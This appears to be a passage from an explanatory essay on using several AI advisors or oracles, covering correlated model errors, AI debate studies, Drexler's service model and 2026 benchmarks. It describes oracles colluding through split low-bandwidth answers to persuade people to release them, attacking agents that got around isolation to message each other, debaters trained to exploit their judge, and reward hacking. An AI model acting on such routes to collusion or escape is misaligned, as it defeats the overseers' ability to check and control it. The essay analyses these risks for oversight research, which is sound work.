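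Some pairs of models are less similar. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between the deviations of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while a group of other models had an average correlation of 0.90. This is hard to reconcile with Spiro's results, though the tasks and measures were different. It would help to know which pairs are independent before relying on any of them for a second opinion.

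Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared judgments could affect job applicants. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Every firm was filling the same job, so some of those people may have been unsuited to it. But if the models ranked a suitable applicant too low, applying to 20 firms was little better than applying to a few.

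People may not have picked up the models' errors yet. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The human forecasts moved towards the forecasts the models would have given, but no more than would be expected if people were just becoming more accurate. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than these models, so they had little reason to copy the models.

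### Asking several oracles

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests building several slightly different oracles and comparing their answers. If two oracles are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time, and even then their answers may differ. If one is nearly a copy of the other, both are wrong almost 10% of the time and make the same mistake. Slightly different oracles are probably closer to the second case. Comparing them would still reveal a random fault in one of them, or tampering with it, and officials could first check the answers on which the oracles disagree.

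The comparison also assumes that the oracles don't work together. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* gives the example of designers who are confident that any 5-bit message is safe. That allows 32 messages, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could put half the question to each of two low-bandwidth oracles, which can only pick from a list of safe answers. Each half would be safe by itself, but together they make a 10-bit message that nobody has checked. If some 10-bit message would persuade people to release both oracles, each gains by supplying its half.

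The paper proposes verifying the first half of the answer, rewarding the first oracle and shutting it down before asking the second. This only works if someone can tell whether half an answer is right, which may be possible for a number but is hard for a vaccine design.

Isolating the oracles from one another may not stop them from coordinating. Two similar oracles might each work out what the other will say without communicating. Isolation can also fail, as it did when the agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way to send one another messages.

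### Paying advisors to disagree

Designers can also reward advisors for exposing each other's errors. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The hope is that lies are easier to expose than to defend.

Suppose the case for a vaccination plan rests on ten claims, each of which rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level then has a million claims, far more than a judge can check. But if one of them is false, the opponent can point out which of the ten top claims fails because of it, then which of the ten claims beneath that one fails, and so on down to the false claim, so the judge has to follow only six steps.

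Debate depends on the opponent being able to find the flaw in an argument. A long argument may contain a mistake that neither debater can locate, which theorists call the obfuscated argument problem, and they have been designing stricter rules to deal with it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a set of rules and proves that, roughly, no other rules could do better on any particular case without further assumptions about the human judgments involved.

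How well debate works in practice is much less clear. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people. People chose between two statements on an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

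That is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give, and the group that read debates started lower, which left more room for improvement. Carro and colleagues also tested people on a related question that the debate hadn't covered, and the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The best human result came from combining several judges' votes, with some votes weighted more than others, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

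Language models gained less from debate as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop might be due to chance. When several similar models deliberated as a panel, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did. The reverse was true in panels of different models, which is some support for mixing them.

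*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second, the critic, could agree or object, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Debate helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once the critic had spoken. A single objection was about as useful as a full debate. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule.

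If they are right, officials would gain something from a second advisor that looks for faults, but only if the officials still have the skill to check its objections and can resist their own biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that human judges were more accurate when they relied on physical or concrete evidence, but no kind of reasoning protected them from the biases it tested. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most of the good results for debate come from experiments in which the judge isn't allowed to see the source material. In those experiments, debaters can help just by quoting it.

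Developers can also use debate in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate training produced less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Carro and colleagues cite another study, in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

Debate cannot correct a mistake that both advisors share. If neither knows that a vaccine ingredient is dangerous, neither will bring it up.

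### Rivals that leave people out

Rivalry among AIs protects people only if the AIs need something from them or if some of the AIs care what happens to them. People who hope that many AIs with different aims will keep one another in check are relying on one of these conditions. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers that distrusted one another agreed on rules for dividing up Africa without inviting any Africans. Superintelligent AIs might settle their disputes as easily at the expense of people who had little to bargain with.

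Competition between companies is different, because companies do need customers. But people tend to prefer a flattering advisor to a critical one, so companies competing for the same users could all produce advisors that flatter.

This is hardly an argument for having only one advisor, since a monopoly has problems of its own. People are better protected when they can switch advisors, when some advisors want them to do well, and when no group of advisors can get what it wants without the people it advises. Adding advisors directly helps only with switching.

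### Superintelligence without a single mind

Some writers think a single advisor is the wrong thing to imagine. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* describes an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services. Researchers already automate parts of their own work, and as they automate more, AI improves faster without any one system having to rewrite itself. This produces a growing collection of services, including some that develop new services. Together they could do everything people expect of a superintelligence, while each one has a limited task and stops when it has finished.

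In an epidemic, one AI service might design vaccines, another predict side effects and a third plan deliveries, and officials would choose among the results. No service would need a long-term aim. Critics reply that a collection of services can behave like an agent even if none of its parts does, particularly if people let it run without choosing among its results. A single general system may also do better than specialized services on work that crosses several fields.

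Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that intelligence has always been social, and that earlier leaps, such as language and writing, came from new ways of connecting minds. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand how they affected the whole economy, so the accounting system was in a sense smarter than he was. Evans and colleagues, all members of a research team at Google, expect the next leap to come from billions of people and AI agents working together, and they reject the idea of building "a single colossal oracle".

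Part of their evidence is an experiment on the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. When these models work on a hard problem, they write something like a discussion among people who question and correct one another, and encouraging this made them more accurate. But all the voices come from the same network, so they are likely to share its blind spots. The result is also compatible with building one enormous mind that argues with itself.

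Their practical proposal is stronger. They want institutions in which AIs with different duties check one another, as the parties do in a courtroom. For example, a labor department's AI could audit a company's hiring software. The obvious weakness is that the AIs may make the same mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The risk would be especially high if the labor department bought its auditor from the supplier of the company's hiring software.

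Superintelligence may turn out to be one system or many. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it as a system more capable than large organizations of people. The paper describes four routes to it, one of which is large groups of cooperating AIs. The other three are making current systems bigger, finding a new kind of AI, and having AI improve itself.

### How the market of late 2026 compares

No single advisor dominates in late 2026, and several developers are close in capability. On *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 84.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 80.4, and GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, 80.0. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) gave scientific tasks to somewhat older models and found success rates of 89.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 88.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, differences that could be chance. Despite the similar success rates, Claude made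 an average of 2.5 errors per task along the way, and GPT-5.4 fewer than 0.1. All these models now have successors, so the scores show that developers have been close but don't establish which one is ahead now.

Evans and colleagues can cite this market as evidence for a plural future. It fits Drexler's picture less well, because he expected many specialized systems. Customers do buy AI as a service, usually for one task at a time, but the same general model answers legal questions, writes software and explains biology.

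People can choose among advisors from different companies, but the evidence on shared errors suggests that they get fewer independent opinions than there are companies. We also can't learn much about the danger of a coup from the market, because that danger depends on the gap between the best system a developer keeps for itself and the best one anyone else can use. Tests of released models can't measure that gap.
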